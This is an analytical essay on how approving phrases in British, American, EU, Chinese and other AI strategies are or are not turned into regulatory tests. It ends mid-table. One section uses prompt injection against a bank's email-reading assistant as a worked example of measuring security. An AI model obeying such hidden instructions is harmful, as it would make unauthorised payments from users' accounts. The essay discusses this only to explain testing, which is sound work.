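# How paired buzzwords in government AI strategies shape what regulators measure

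## The words, and the steps from a word to a test

Governments that publish artificial intelligence (AI) strategies usually describe the AI they want with a few approving adjectives. Britain has promised "safe and ethical" innovation, Australia "safe and responsible" AI, and the United States "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use. A *paired phrase* is two or more approving adjectives joined in an official text to describe the AI a government wants. Such phrases appear in budgets, executive orders, discussion papers and a United Nations General Assembly resolution.

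To test whether a hiring tool or a chatbot is "safe", a regulator has to decide what to observe, how to count it, and what count is good enough. Some governments have made those decisions for some systems, but many have not. There are three competing explanations for the difference. The first is that vague wording let officials postpone the tests. The second is that broad wording gave legislators something they could all vote for, and tests came later, in binding law. The third is that the wording hardly mattered, because testing followed accidents, scandals and new capabilities. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the words mean and how far each government has got in turning them into tests.

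### The phrases, 2017 to 2026

An early example is the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* from China's cabinet, the State Council (2017), which called for AI development to be 安全、可靠、可控. The *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a group of China specialists, has "safe, reliable, and controllable", though the first word, *anquan*, can equally mean "secure". In June 2019, China's national committee on AI governance added "responsible AI" in its *Governance Principles for the New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*.

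Britain's phrase began with three adjectives and was soon cut to two. HM Treasury's *Autumn Budget 2017* (2017) announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to ensure "safe, ethical and ground-breaking innovation" in AI. The UK government's summary of the same Budget, *Building the new economy*, shortened this to "safe, ethical innovation". By June 2018, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport was using "safe and ethical innovation" in its *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018).

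The European Union settled on one word, "trustworthy". An expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and divided the word into "lawful", "ethical" and "robust". Six weeks later the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, adopted its *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which it calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The recommendation is about "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", and the current version keeps those words.

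"Trustworthy" also entered American policy. In *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, Stix (2022) compared American policy documents from before and after December 2018, when the EU group released its first draft. She found no variant of "trustworthy AI" in the earlier documents and several in the later ones, including presidential orders of 2019 and 2020. She does not claim that the Americans copied the term, because many similar terms were in circulation.

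Later phrases mostly recombine the same words. In June 2023, Australia's industry department published a discussion paper titled *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 combined "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy", and the UN General Assembly used the same three words in the title of a March 2024 resolution. That month, India's cabinet approved a national AI programme with a strand called "Safe & Trusted AI". The Indian government used the phrase again for a working group at the AI summit it hosted in February 2026.

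| Date | Issuer and document | Adjectives | What they describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China: State Council, AI development plan | 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable, and controllable") | development of AI |
| November 2017 | Britain: HM Treasury, Autumn Budget | "safe, ethical and ground-breaking" | innovation |
| June 2018 | Britain: Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, consultation | "safe and ethical" | innovation |
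| February 2019 | United States: order on American leadership in AI, as quoted by Stix | "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" | systems that use AI |
| April 2019 | EU: expert group's guidelines, European Commission | "trustworthy" | AI |
| May 2019 | OECD, Recommendation | "responsible"; "trustworthy" | stewardship; AI |
| June 2019 | China: national committee on AI governance, principles | 负责任 ("responsible") | AI |
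| December 2020 | United States: order on AI in the federal government, title as given by Stix | "trustworthy" | AI |
| June 2023 | Australia: industry department, discussion paper | "safe and responsible" | AI |
| October 2023 | United States: executive order on AI | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | development and use of AI |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly, resolution | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | AI systems |
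| March 2024 | India: national AI programme | "Safe & Trusted" | AI |

The last column matters because systems and human activities need different checks. A tester can run a system a thousand times. Innovation, development, stewardship and use are things people do, so checking them means reading records and interviewing people. A phrase about "safe innovation" therefore points towards an audit of a company, if it points to any check at all, while a phrase about "safe systems" points towards a test of a product.

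The grammar is a limited guide to what officials will measure, though. The Chinese phrase describes "development" and states the goal loosely, but a few pages later in the same plan the State Council asked fairly specifically for systematic test methods, a set of indicators and a testing platform spanning several fields. It also wanted the country to be able to assess AI safety by 2025.

### What the five words ordinarily refer to

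"Safe" and "secure" are the easiest to tell apart. A safe system does not cause unacceptable harm in the conditions it is likely to meet, including unlucky ones. A secure system withstands deliberate attempts to break it. For example, a car that brakes late in the rain is unsafe, while one whose brakes a stranger can switch off by radio is insecure, even if it drives for years without incident.

"Safe" and "secure" call for different tests. A tester can check whether a system is safe by sampling ordinary and unlucky situations, but checking whether it is secure takes an opponent, and a good opponent changes tactics after each failure. The OECD's principles treat the two as distinct. *OECD Council adopts AI recommendations*, a summary by Digital Watch, says systems should be "robust, secure, and safe" throughout their life.

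"Ethical" is harder, because the tester first has to ask *whose* ethics. In the staff paper *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations*, Hogenhout (2021) takes ethics to be a community's standards of right and wrong, which differ between cultures and change over time. He arranges values in layers, from core values grounded in human rights, through constitutional ones such as privacy and the rule of law, to those of particular groups and individuals. Agreement on a test is presumably easier to reach for values near the core. Stix mentions, but sets aside, a further ambiguity. Most people take "ethical AI" to mean AI that fits common moral values, but some take it to mean a machine that itself behaves morally.

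Stix observes that writers tend to apply "responsible" to those who build and deploy AI, and to their conduct, while they mostly apply the other adjectives to the system itself. The Chinese principles of 2019 fit her observation. The governance committee addressed all eight to the parties involved in developing AI, and one principle is shared responsibility, although the title attaches "responsible" to the AI. To check whether a company is responsible, an inspector would look at who approved a release, who watches for faults afterwards and who answers for the damage. The inspector would learn rather little of this from running the model.

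Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "responsible" either. Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 254 papers and found only five that set out what makes AI "responsible". Their lists range from four ingredients to twelve. All five include fairness, accountability and transparency, but only two include safety. A regulator who looked to those papers for a definition would therefore have had five to choose from. They also found people using "responsible", "ethical" and "trustworthy" interchangeably. The search was limited to 2020 and 2021 and to papers that mentioned privacy, so the review covers only part of the field.

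Stix counts at least five meanings of "trustworthy". Some concern the technology, such as whether it works properly or deserves its users' trust. Others concern whether people see or experience it as trustworthy. Researchers can study the first kind by running the system and the second by surveying people. The results may be unrelated, because people can trust something that doesn't deserve it. Read literally, India's "trusted" belongs to the second kind, although Indian officials surely want more than public trust.

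Stix doubts that the word "trustworthy" suits machines. She points out that passengers board a plane without calling it that. They rely on others having tested it and found that it passed the necessary thresholds.

Stix credits the EU with being the first government to tie its chosen word to clear, verifiable requirements and, as of 2022, the only one. But Göllner and colleagues complain that EU papers keep changing their terms and never define trustworthy AI concretely. Both can be right, because they were reading different documents, and a definition in one document does not automatically carry over to the next. Stix had in mind the expert group's 2019 guidelines. Göllner and colleagues were reading the Commission's later strategy papers, which describe the goal as "human-centric, sustainable, secure, inclusive and trustworthy" AI in one place and "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI" in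 another.

### Three readings of "and"

Even when both adjectives in a pair are defined, the "and" between them leaves open whether they set one condition or two. Lawyers have long argued about this question in the US Constitution, which lets Congress pass laws that are "necessary and proper" and forbids punishments that are "cruel and unusual". The usual approach treats each phrase as two conditions. When a law is disputed, for instance, the Supreme Court considers first whether it is necessary and then whether it is proper.

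Samuel Bray (2016), in *"Necessary AND Proper" and "Cruel AND Unusual"*, thinks this is a mistake. He reads both phrases as hendiadys, a figure of speech in which two words joined by a conjunction express one complex idea, as in "nice and fat". On his reading, "cruel and unusual" means "unusually cruel", in the sense of innovative in its cruelty. A court that reads the phrase this way no longer works through a sequence of separate inquiries, according to an extract from the article in *Cruel AND Unusual?*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

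Elizabeth Fajans and Mary Falk disagreed with him in a reply subtitled "What Part of 'and' Don't You Understand?", which the Volokh Conspiracy introduced in *A challenge to hendiadys in the law*.

A third reading treats the two words as aims that may conflict. Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport came close to this reading in 2018. It expected ethical and innovative uses of data to be "often" mutually reinforcing, because ethical rules would build trust and trust would bring business, but it conceded that the new Centre might in some cases have to clarify trade-offs between them. "Safe" and "ethical" could conflict in the same way.

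In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants a chatbot to read patients' messages and decide who needs an ambulance. The government has said that such tools must be "safe and ethical". The hospital tests the chatbot on 1,000 past emergencies, 800 from patients who write fluent English and 200 from patients who don't. The chatbot misses 8 emergencies in the first group and 12 in the second. Overall, it misses 2%, which is within the 3% limit the hospital set beforehand.

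If the words are two separate conditions, the hospital runs two tests. The chatbot passes the safety test described above. For the ethics test, suppose the hospital checks that the chatbot tells patients they are talking to a machine and asks permission before storing their messages. The chatbot does both, so it passes this test too and goes into service.

If the words are one blended idea, something like "ethically safe", the hospital has to ask how the danger falls on different patients. The chatbot then fails, because it misses 1% of emergencies among fluent writers but 6% among the others, which is twice the rate the hospital accepts. A careful hospital might have caught the problem with a fairness check in its separate ethics test, but that check could have compared waiting times or politeness instead. The blended reading requires the hospital to compare missed emergencies. It isn't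 stricter in every way, though. A chatbot that stored everyone's messages without asking could pass, because this would put nobody in more danger.

Now suppose the two words name aims that conflict. The supplier offers a second version that reads each patient's full medical history and misses 8 emergencies in 1,000 instead of 20, but it also sends those histories to the supplier. The hospital has to test both versions and report how many emergencies each one misses and how much private information it sends. A pass mark on either number can't determine which version to use, so somebody with the authority must decide whether catching 12 more emergencies per 1,000 is worth the loss of privacy.

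Bray was writing about a constitution, where judges must choose a reading to decide a case. A sentence in a Budget rarely comes before a judge, so whoever designs the test picks the reading, often without noticing.

### From word to consequence

Turning an adjective into a working test takes several decisions. The word first becomes a *principle*, a general aim with no stated way to check it. A *requirement* places a duty on a named party. A *metric* is the number a test produces, a *pass mark* is the value the system must reach, and a consequence is what happens to a system that falls short. The hardest part is turning an abstract word into something one can observe and count, which social scientists call *operationalisation*. A standards body often helps with this by publishing a *technical standard*, a document on how to meet or check a requirement.

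One example is the word "secure" applied to an AI assistant that reads a bank customer's email and can make payments. An attacker may hide instructions in an email, for example to transfer money to a stranger, hoping the assistant will obey them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. All the entries below are invented.

| Step | What it could look like for "secure" |
|---|---|
| Word | "Secure AI" |
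| Principle | AI systems should resist attack |
| Requirement | The supplier must test the assistant against hidden instructions before a bank uses it |
| Metric | Share of attack attempts that end in an unauthorised payment |
| Pass mark | No more than 1% |
| Consequence | The bank may not switch the assistant on |

The metric is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, and most of the disagreement is over what to count. Somebody has to choose which attacks to try. A supplier who uses last year's well-known tricks will get a lower rate than one who hires skilled attackers and gives them a month. Somebody also has to define success. If the assistant prepares the payment and then asks the customer to confirm it, two honest testers could disagree about whether the attack succeeded and report very different rates for the same product.

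A pass mark needs to come with a minimum number of attempts. If a tester makes 500 attempts and 4 succeed, the measured rate is 0.8%, which is under a 1% pass mark. But with so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2% and 2%, so the tester can't tell whether the assistant meets the mark. Even a tester who sees no successes needs about 300 attempts to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1%.

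An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.8% and *k* at 100, that is about 55%, so an attacker who sent a hundred emails would succeed more often than not against the assistant that "passed". Real attempts are not independent (a filter that stops a trick once will probably stop it again, while a clever attacker learns from each failure), so the true figure could be lower or higher. But a regulator who writes "1% of attempts" and one who writes "1% of attackers with a hundred tries each" have set very different requirements, and both could claim to be measuring "secure". Which of the two measures better deserves the name is a question of *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures the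 property it is named after.

Real policies often stop partway down the table. According to Stix, the EU's expert group agreed on four principles, including fairness and the prevention of harm, and derived seven "key requirements" from them. The group also added an assessment list that, according to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, was meant to help verify each requirement. Most governments had not got that far by 2019. But the guidelines were not binding, so nobody had to meet the requirements, and the assessment list was a set of questions for developers to ask themselves, with no pass mark.

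### Four degrees of obligation

Governments also differ in how strictly they require anyone to run a test. A four-level scale is enough to compare them, and the bank's assistant can serve as the example again.

1. **Voluntary test.** The supplier attacks its own assistant if it wants to, and may keep the results to itself.
2. **Duty to test by a method of one's own choice.** The law obliges the supplier to test, but the supplier picks the attacks, the number of attempts and the definition of success.
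3. **Duty to test by a prescribed method.** A regulator or a standards body fixes those choices, so that a bank can compare one supplier's figure with another's. No figure counts as a failure.
4. **Prescribed method with a pass mark.** The supplier must use the fixed method and must reach the fixed value.

A *testing mandate* is a binding duty to test an AI system or to let someone else test it, and it begins at the second degree. The degrees follow the steps in the earlier table fairly closely. At the second degree the law sets only the requirement, at the third it also sets the metric, and at the fourth it sets the pass mark as well.

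The scale doesn't measure how demanding a test is. A supplier at the first degree may hire the best attackers available, while a supplier at the fourth may only have to pass a test with an outdated list of attacks and a low pass mark. A high degree doesn't guarantee consequences either. If no authority asks for the results, a fourth-degree rule may change less than a voluntary test that a large bank insists on seeing before it signs a contract.

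## The view that vague wording postponed testing

The first of the three explanations is that a phrase such as "safe and ethical" let governments put off deciding what to test. They could announce a position on AI, companies could agree with it, and testing could stay voluntary for years.

### Ethics washing

Critics often call this "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) credits the term to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner complains that policymakers all agreed something must be done about technology, could not say what, and settled on ethics as the "easy" alternative to regulation.

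Wagner's main example is the European Commission, which in 2018 planned to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter was already law, so he asks why the Commission didn't simply call for its implementation. The guidelines were voluntary, so nobody could go to court over a breach of them. The Commission later threatened stricter rules, but it never said what would trigger them. Wagner concludes that companies would probably have to violate the guidelines often, and publicly, before the Commission made them binding.

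The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote those guidelines, made the harsher accusation that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time" and delay effective regulation. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) quoted this remark with approval. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, reconstructs what happened from interviews with members. Of the 52 experts, 26 came from companies or their lobby associations and four were specialists in ethics. The group had asked Metzinger and a colleague to list uses of AI that Europe should rule out, and their list included citizen scoring and automatic facial identification. Industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines", and the final text refers instead to "tensions" to be weighed.

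The group also had to advise the Commission on legislation. In November 2018 it suspended that discussion because it feared the ethics guidelines would be late, so writing about ethics delayed work on law for some months.

This is decent evidence, but it covers one committee over a short period and comes largely from two dissatisfied members. The head of Digitaleurope, the lobby association they blamed, declined to comment. The Commission later proposed a binding law, in April 2021. In the op-ed extracts that make up Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines "deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. Klöver and Fanta thought parts of them remarkably concrete.

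Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing by technology companies is increasing, but warns that its critics can end up "ethics bashing", or dismissing moral argument along with its misuse. Her warning is reasonable, because a regulator testing for fairness needs moral argument to decide what to count.

The view doesn't depend on bad faith, though. A vague phrase can hold up a test even if everybody who endorses it is sincere.

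### Four mechanisms of delay

By 2019, companies, governments and others had issued at least 84 statements of AI ethics, according to *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019). Mittelstadt points out that a developer gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable duties, and can improve its reputation at once.

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth £5 million to a company. A careful company could pass a serious test for £1 million, while a careless one would have to rebuild its product for £20 million. Only the careful company would take the test, so customers would learn something from the result. Signing a vaguely worded statement would cost both companies almost nothing, so both would sign and customers would learn nothing. A signature is informative only if it costs careful companies less than the reputation is worth and costs careless companies more.

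The delay comes from how governments use the signed declarations, which Mittelstadt argues give policymakers a reason not to regulate. The research he cites on professional codes suggests that this is a poor reason. One meta-analysis found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture.

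Without a pass mark, no test result can show that a system has failed. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 3 conversations out of 1,000, a minister can call it safe and a critic can call it unsafe without either being wrong. Because testing can't settle that disagreement, officials have little reason to pay for it.

The word "trustworthy" gives officials an easier number to collect. *The problem with trust* (Krüger and Wilson, 2022) reviewed more than 100 publications on AI and society, including 29 government strategies and white papers. It found writers treating public trust as something people should give blindly, as a resource, or as a means of unlocking economic value. The Nordic Council of Ministers, for example, called trust "a type of gold", and Norway's strategy described trustworthy AI as a possible advantage in global competition. Krüger and Wilson object that nobody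 then asks whether the systems deserve the trust.

The study acknowledges that its sample is selective, and it examines the language of the documents rather than what governments later tested. It therefore can't show that vague wording delayed testing, though the wording could plausibly have that effect. A government that wants public trust can measure it with an opinion poll, and a favorable result takes away some of the pressure to test the product.

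Joining two goals with "and" hides the trade-offs between them. In the hospital example, doctors may prefer the chatbot that misses fewer emergencies, while privacy lawyers may prefer the one that doesn't share medical histories. Both groups can support "safe and ethical" AI, and they won't find out that they disagree until somebody designs the test.

Single words can hide the same kind of conflict. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared ethics guidelines from companies, public bodies and research institutions. The guidelines converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they covered and how to put them into practice. Mittelstadt considers "fairness" an essentially contested concept, which reasonable people interpret differently because of their political and philosophical beliefs. He warns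 against mistaking a compromise over words for a consensus.

*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, reports that "trustworthy AI" still has no widely accepted definition, and attributes this to conflicting worldviews rather than a technical gap. If that is right, any definition precise enough to test will disappoint some of the term's supporters, and postponing the definition keeps everyone's support.

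**The hard choices pass to a later body.** Mittelstadt says that AI ethics kicks its hard part, turning concepts into practice, "down the road like the proverbial can". He contrasts this with medicine, which also works from broad principles. Over many years, ethics committees, licensing boards and malpractice law have turned those principles into rules for particular cases, and a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise. AI developers had nothing comparable in 2019, so each company could interpret "fair" or "safe" for itself.

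Delegating a decision to a specialist body can be sensible, because that body may well write a better test than a finance ministry would. But it needs expertise, a deadline and the power to decide. If any of these is missing, the decision can be delayed for a long time.

Mittelstadt would not want officials to solve these problems by adopting whatever metric is available. He warns that people may oversimplify ethical debates to make the concepts computable. He recommends independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems, and he expects some disagreements to be permanent. On his account, some delay in measuring whether a system is "ethical" is justified.

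### Britain since 2017

The best national evidence for this view comes from Britain. In its November 2017 Budget, the Treasury left the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to work out what "safe" and "ethical" innovation required. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport designed the Centre as an advisory body without regulatory powers. The department planned to put the Centre on a statutory footing later, which would have made it harder for ministers to ignore or abolish, but ministers never brought forward the legislation.

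The Centre did produce useful work. In 2020 it published a review of bias in algorithmic decisions, covering recruitment, finance, policing and local government. The review recommended requiring public bodies to disclose algorithms that significantly influence decisions about people. In 2021 the Centre helped to write a standard form for such disclosures and published a "roadmap" for an industry of firms that would check AI systems. None of this obliged developers to test anything, and the Centre had no authority to set a pass mark. In February 2024 the government dropped "ethics" from the Centre's name and called it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, by then a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

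By that time ministers had passed the problem to existing regulators. Their white paper of March 2023 set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It asked regulators to apply these within their own fields but gave the principles no statutory force. The regulators had to work out what "safe" meant more than five years after the Budget.

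The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models. One speaker in a parliamentary debate, quoted by Westminster Brief, complained that the government had then "stalled". In April 2026 a parliamentary question raised the idea of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that Britain preferred to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

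In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reviewed the position of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Britain has no legislative framework for their safety. The government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, relies on developers' cooperation to test models. The first of the ten gaps the committee lists is that nobody has defined which harms are acceptable or where the risk thresholds lie. Nine years after the Budget, Britain therefore still had no basis for counting a test result as a failure.

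On 6 December 2026, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds responded on the BBC to the calls for a law. His response followed a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He rejected legislation requiring independent tests of advanced models because Britain might lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026). *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that losing the frontier models "would be counterproductive". Britain therefore remains at the first degree of obligation for frontier models.

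The sequence fits the fourth mechanism well. The Treasury passed the question to the Centre, later ministers passed it to the regulators, and the committee has now asked the government to take it back. Whether the *wording* caused the delay is less clear. The 2023 principles were more specific than the 2017 phrase but also came with no testing mandate, and the ministers who wrote them said openly that they wanted to avoid burdening business.

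Reynolds's reason has even less to do with wording. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, and a sharper definition of "safe" in 2017 would not have changed that. His worry about access has some basis. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, and had since changed its mind. The committee could reasonably draw the opposite lesson, that testing that relies on goodwill is fragile, but both arguments are about bargaining power.

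Vague wording probably explains the delay in testing better for the early years than for recent ones. Until about 2023, ministers rarely had to refuse a specific test because few people had proposed one. By December 2026 they had a specific proposal, and Reynolds plainly rejected it.

British law is stricter in some narrower areas. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for instance, self-driving cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a manufacturer needs authorisation before its cars may drive themselves on the road. Defenders of this view could attribute that strictness to the Act's more precise wording. But carmakers had already needed approval for decades, so it may come more from that tradition than from the wording.

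### What American agencies did with their orders

The United States wrote more of its AI policy as legal duties, which makes delay easier to measure. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined how far the federal government had carried out the 2019 order on AI leadership, the 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. A first version of the findings appeared as Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022).

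They divided the laws into 45 duties and searched the public record in October and November 2022 for signs that officials had fulfilled each one. Where a duty was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

| Law | Duties | Fulfilled | No clear public evidence | Not fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order, 2019 | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI order, 2020 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
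| AI in Government Act, 2020 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **45** | **12** | **26** | **7** |

(These counts are worked back from the percentages that Lawrence and colleagues give. Their text says 11 duties fulfilled, but only 12 fits their figure of 27%, and their own table has two column headings the wrong way round.)

The researchers also examined two duties that applied to many agencies. The first was to publish a plan describing the agency's powers to regulate AI. Of 41 agencies that probably had to do this, five did. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section. The second was to publish an inventory of the agency's own uses of AI, and 168 of 220 agencies had no uses listed anywhere. Many of those may have had no AI to list, so the researchers checked 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using AI. Of these, 23 had published no inventory.

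Some of this evidence supports the view that vague wording delays action. Outsiders could not verify compliance with 12 of the 16 duties in the trustworthy AI order, an example of the second mechanism. The order was also unclear about which agencies it covered, what counted as AI, and whether an agency without AI had to say so. Within the two executive orders, officials fulfilled duties with a deadline and a specific product more often than other duties.

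But many of the unmet duties were specific and had deadlines. The AI in Government Act set four deadlines, and officials missed all of them. The government's personnel office had to send Congress a plan for a new job category for AI specialists by May 2021, and guidance on buying AI and reducing discriminatory effects was due by October 2021. These duties were clear without a theory of trustworthiness. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, which ambiguity made worse. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of new PhDs in machine learning went into government in 2020.

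The delay in testing may have had other causes. For example, President Trump signed the trustworthy AI order a few weeks before leaving office, and agencies may not have expected it to last.

The ambiguity the researchers describe was mostly in the words "agency" and "AI". Even with a perfect definition of "trustworthy", a sub-agency would not have known whether to file its own inventory. Confusion also does not easily explain why Customs and Border Protection's facial recognition system was missing from the published list, since the agency had already built a public website about it. The researchers could most easily check duties to produce plans, reports and lists, rather than duties to test AI systems, so their study is only indirect evidence about testing.

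Later events also point towards capacity and attention. After the first version of the study came out, at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. Brookings Institution (2026) counts more than 3,600 reported uses of AI across 41 agencies, after a fivefold rise between 2023 and 2025, but still finds implementation very uneven. Part of the rise must reflect greater use of AI, but reporting increased without "trustworthy" becoming any clearer.

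Vague wording and a shortage of specialist staff can reinforce each other. When the White House leaves a term undefined, each agency has to use staff time to define it, which will be hardest for the agencies with the fewest specialists. A well-staffed regulator might turn the same vague instruction into a decent test within a year.

### What the view predicts

If vague wording postpones testing, vaguer wording should go with later and weaker tests. A fair comparison has to judge the wording as it stood when officials issued the document, because any phrase that led to a test will look precise in hindsight. One rough measure of vagueness is how far a document goes from using a term to attaching consequences to it. Britain's 2017 Budget only used the term, while the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines added principles and non-binding requirements. On this view, the EU should have reached stronger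 obligations sooner than Britain.

If the view is right, tests for "secure", which has a fairly settled meaning, should also arrive before tests for "ethical" when both words appear in the same phrase. A government that defines its terms should make progress even if it hires nobody new, whereas if capacity is the real obstacle, the definitions will go unused. The view would be hard to defend if equally vague words were followed by strict, early tests in one country and no tests in another.

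## The view that broad wording made binding rules possible

The European Union's expert group built its 2019 guidelines around the word "trustworthy", which appeared five years later in the opening paragraph of a binding law, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The second explanation is that the word helped produce the law. People who have to agree on a test first may never start, whereas a broad phrase lets them commit to a goal and argue about the details later. Even if vague wording delays a test by several years, the test might not exist without it.

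### Why vagueness can be useful

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. Three judges might all rule that a rejected job applicant may see her test score, one for privacy, one for fairness and one because informed applicants improve the labour market. When judges disagree about an abstraction, they can move to something more specific.

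AI strategists did nearly the reverse, because they agreed on an abstraction and left the particulars open. A later essay, Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), fits them better. It distinguishes agreement on abstract formulations, such as "freedom of speech", from agreement on particular practices. People need abstract agreement to write a constitution, but they also have to agree on particular practices to live under it.

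A law on AI plausibly needs both broad wording and specific duties. A trade union and a software company can each endorse "trustworthy AI" and mean different things by it. Later they can both accept a duty to keep a system's logs for six months, the union because it wants evidence for lawsuits and the company because it wants a defence against them. An inspector can then check the logs even though the union and the company still have no shared idea of what makes AI trustworthy.

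In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg made a similar case about organisations. He argued that clarity is a poor yardstick for them because their members have several goals, which often conflict. Strategic ambiguity, as he called it, can "foster agreement on abstractions without limiting specific interpretations" (quoted in The Uncertainty Project's *What is the right amount of strategic ambiguity*), and it also makes change easier. But Eisenberg added that ambiguity preserves privileged positions, which is close to the complaint critics make about ethics washing. His theory explains why leaders like broad phrases, but it doesn't predict whether a test will follow.

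Where the ambiguity occurs may matter more. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018), a case study of a cooperative, found that vague bylaws let members reinterpret their goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent, but vague job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis. One cooperative is weak evidence about legislation, but the contrast applies fairly naturally because a strategy resembles the bylaws and a tester's instructions resemble the job descriptions.

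Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares legal commands by cost. He calls a precise command a rule and an open-ended one a standard (unrelated to the technical standards that standards bodies publish). Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret each time someone applies them.

Suppose a precise fairness test for hiring software costs £10 million to develop and £20,000 to apply to each product. A law that only requires "fair" software costs £1 million to draft, but each supplier then spends £80,000 per product working out what it means. The precise test costs £9 million more at the start but saves £60,000 per product, so it becomes cheaper after 150 products. A legislator who expects only 20 products, or expects the technology to change before the 150th, should choose the broad wording.

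However, Kaplow was comparing two kinds of law. An open standard gets its content when a judge or agency applies it to someone's conduct. Nobody had to apply the phrase "safe, ethical innovation" in Britain's 2017 Budget, so his argument supports a broadly worded statute much better than it supports a slogan.

### How the European experts filled in the word

The European Commission's 2018 AI strategy promised both an ethical and a legal framework, and the Commission appointed 52 experts to start on the ethical one. In their December 2018 draft, the experts divided trustworthy AI into two parts. It needed an "ethical purpose", which covered fundamental rights, existing regulation and core values, and it had to be technically robust and reliable.

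The European Commission received more than 500 comments on the draft. In the final version of April 2019, the experts gave legal compliance a separate heading, which produced "lawful, ethical and robust". They also widened "robust" to include a system's effect on society. Each of the three is "necessary but not sufficient", according to the extract in The IT Law Wiki, so the group used "and" to join separate conditions. The group still expected some ethical requirements to conflict, and the final version said more than the draft about reconciling them, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

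The experts placed four principles under "ethical": respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning people can understand what a system does and why. They derived seven requirements from these principles and gave some detail for each. For example, "technical robustness and safety" includes a fallback plan, accuracy and reproducible results, and "accountability" includes audits and a way for people to obtain redress.

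From 26 June to 1 December 2019, the Commission invited anyone interested to try out the assessment list and collected reactions through a survey, in-depth interviews and an online forum. The experts published the final list in July 2020 as a checklist and a prototype web tool. It was still voluntary, so it belongs at the first degree of obligation.

Stix, who had coordinated the expert group's work, calls its requirements clear and verifiable, but engineers have found them harder to use than that implies. Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, write that turning the seven requirements into concrete ones "remains challenging". They propose a method and illustrate it with a tool that screens job applications. One of their sample entries requires a plain-language explanation for every decision.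 An inspector could check whether an explanation exists, but would still have to decide how plain it must be and how to tell whether it is true. Judging by this example, the requirements named subjects for tests but left most of the work of working out how to test them undone.

### What became of the seven requirements

The Commission proposed a law in April 2021, and Stix noticed that its obligations closely matched the seven requirements. Legislators wrote in the final text's recitals that rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 guidelines into account. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law without imposing duties, and a *high-risk system* is one used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring or credit.

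| Requirement in 2019 | Binding duties in the 2024 Act | What stayed in recitals or voluntary codes |
|---|---|---|
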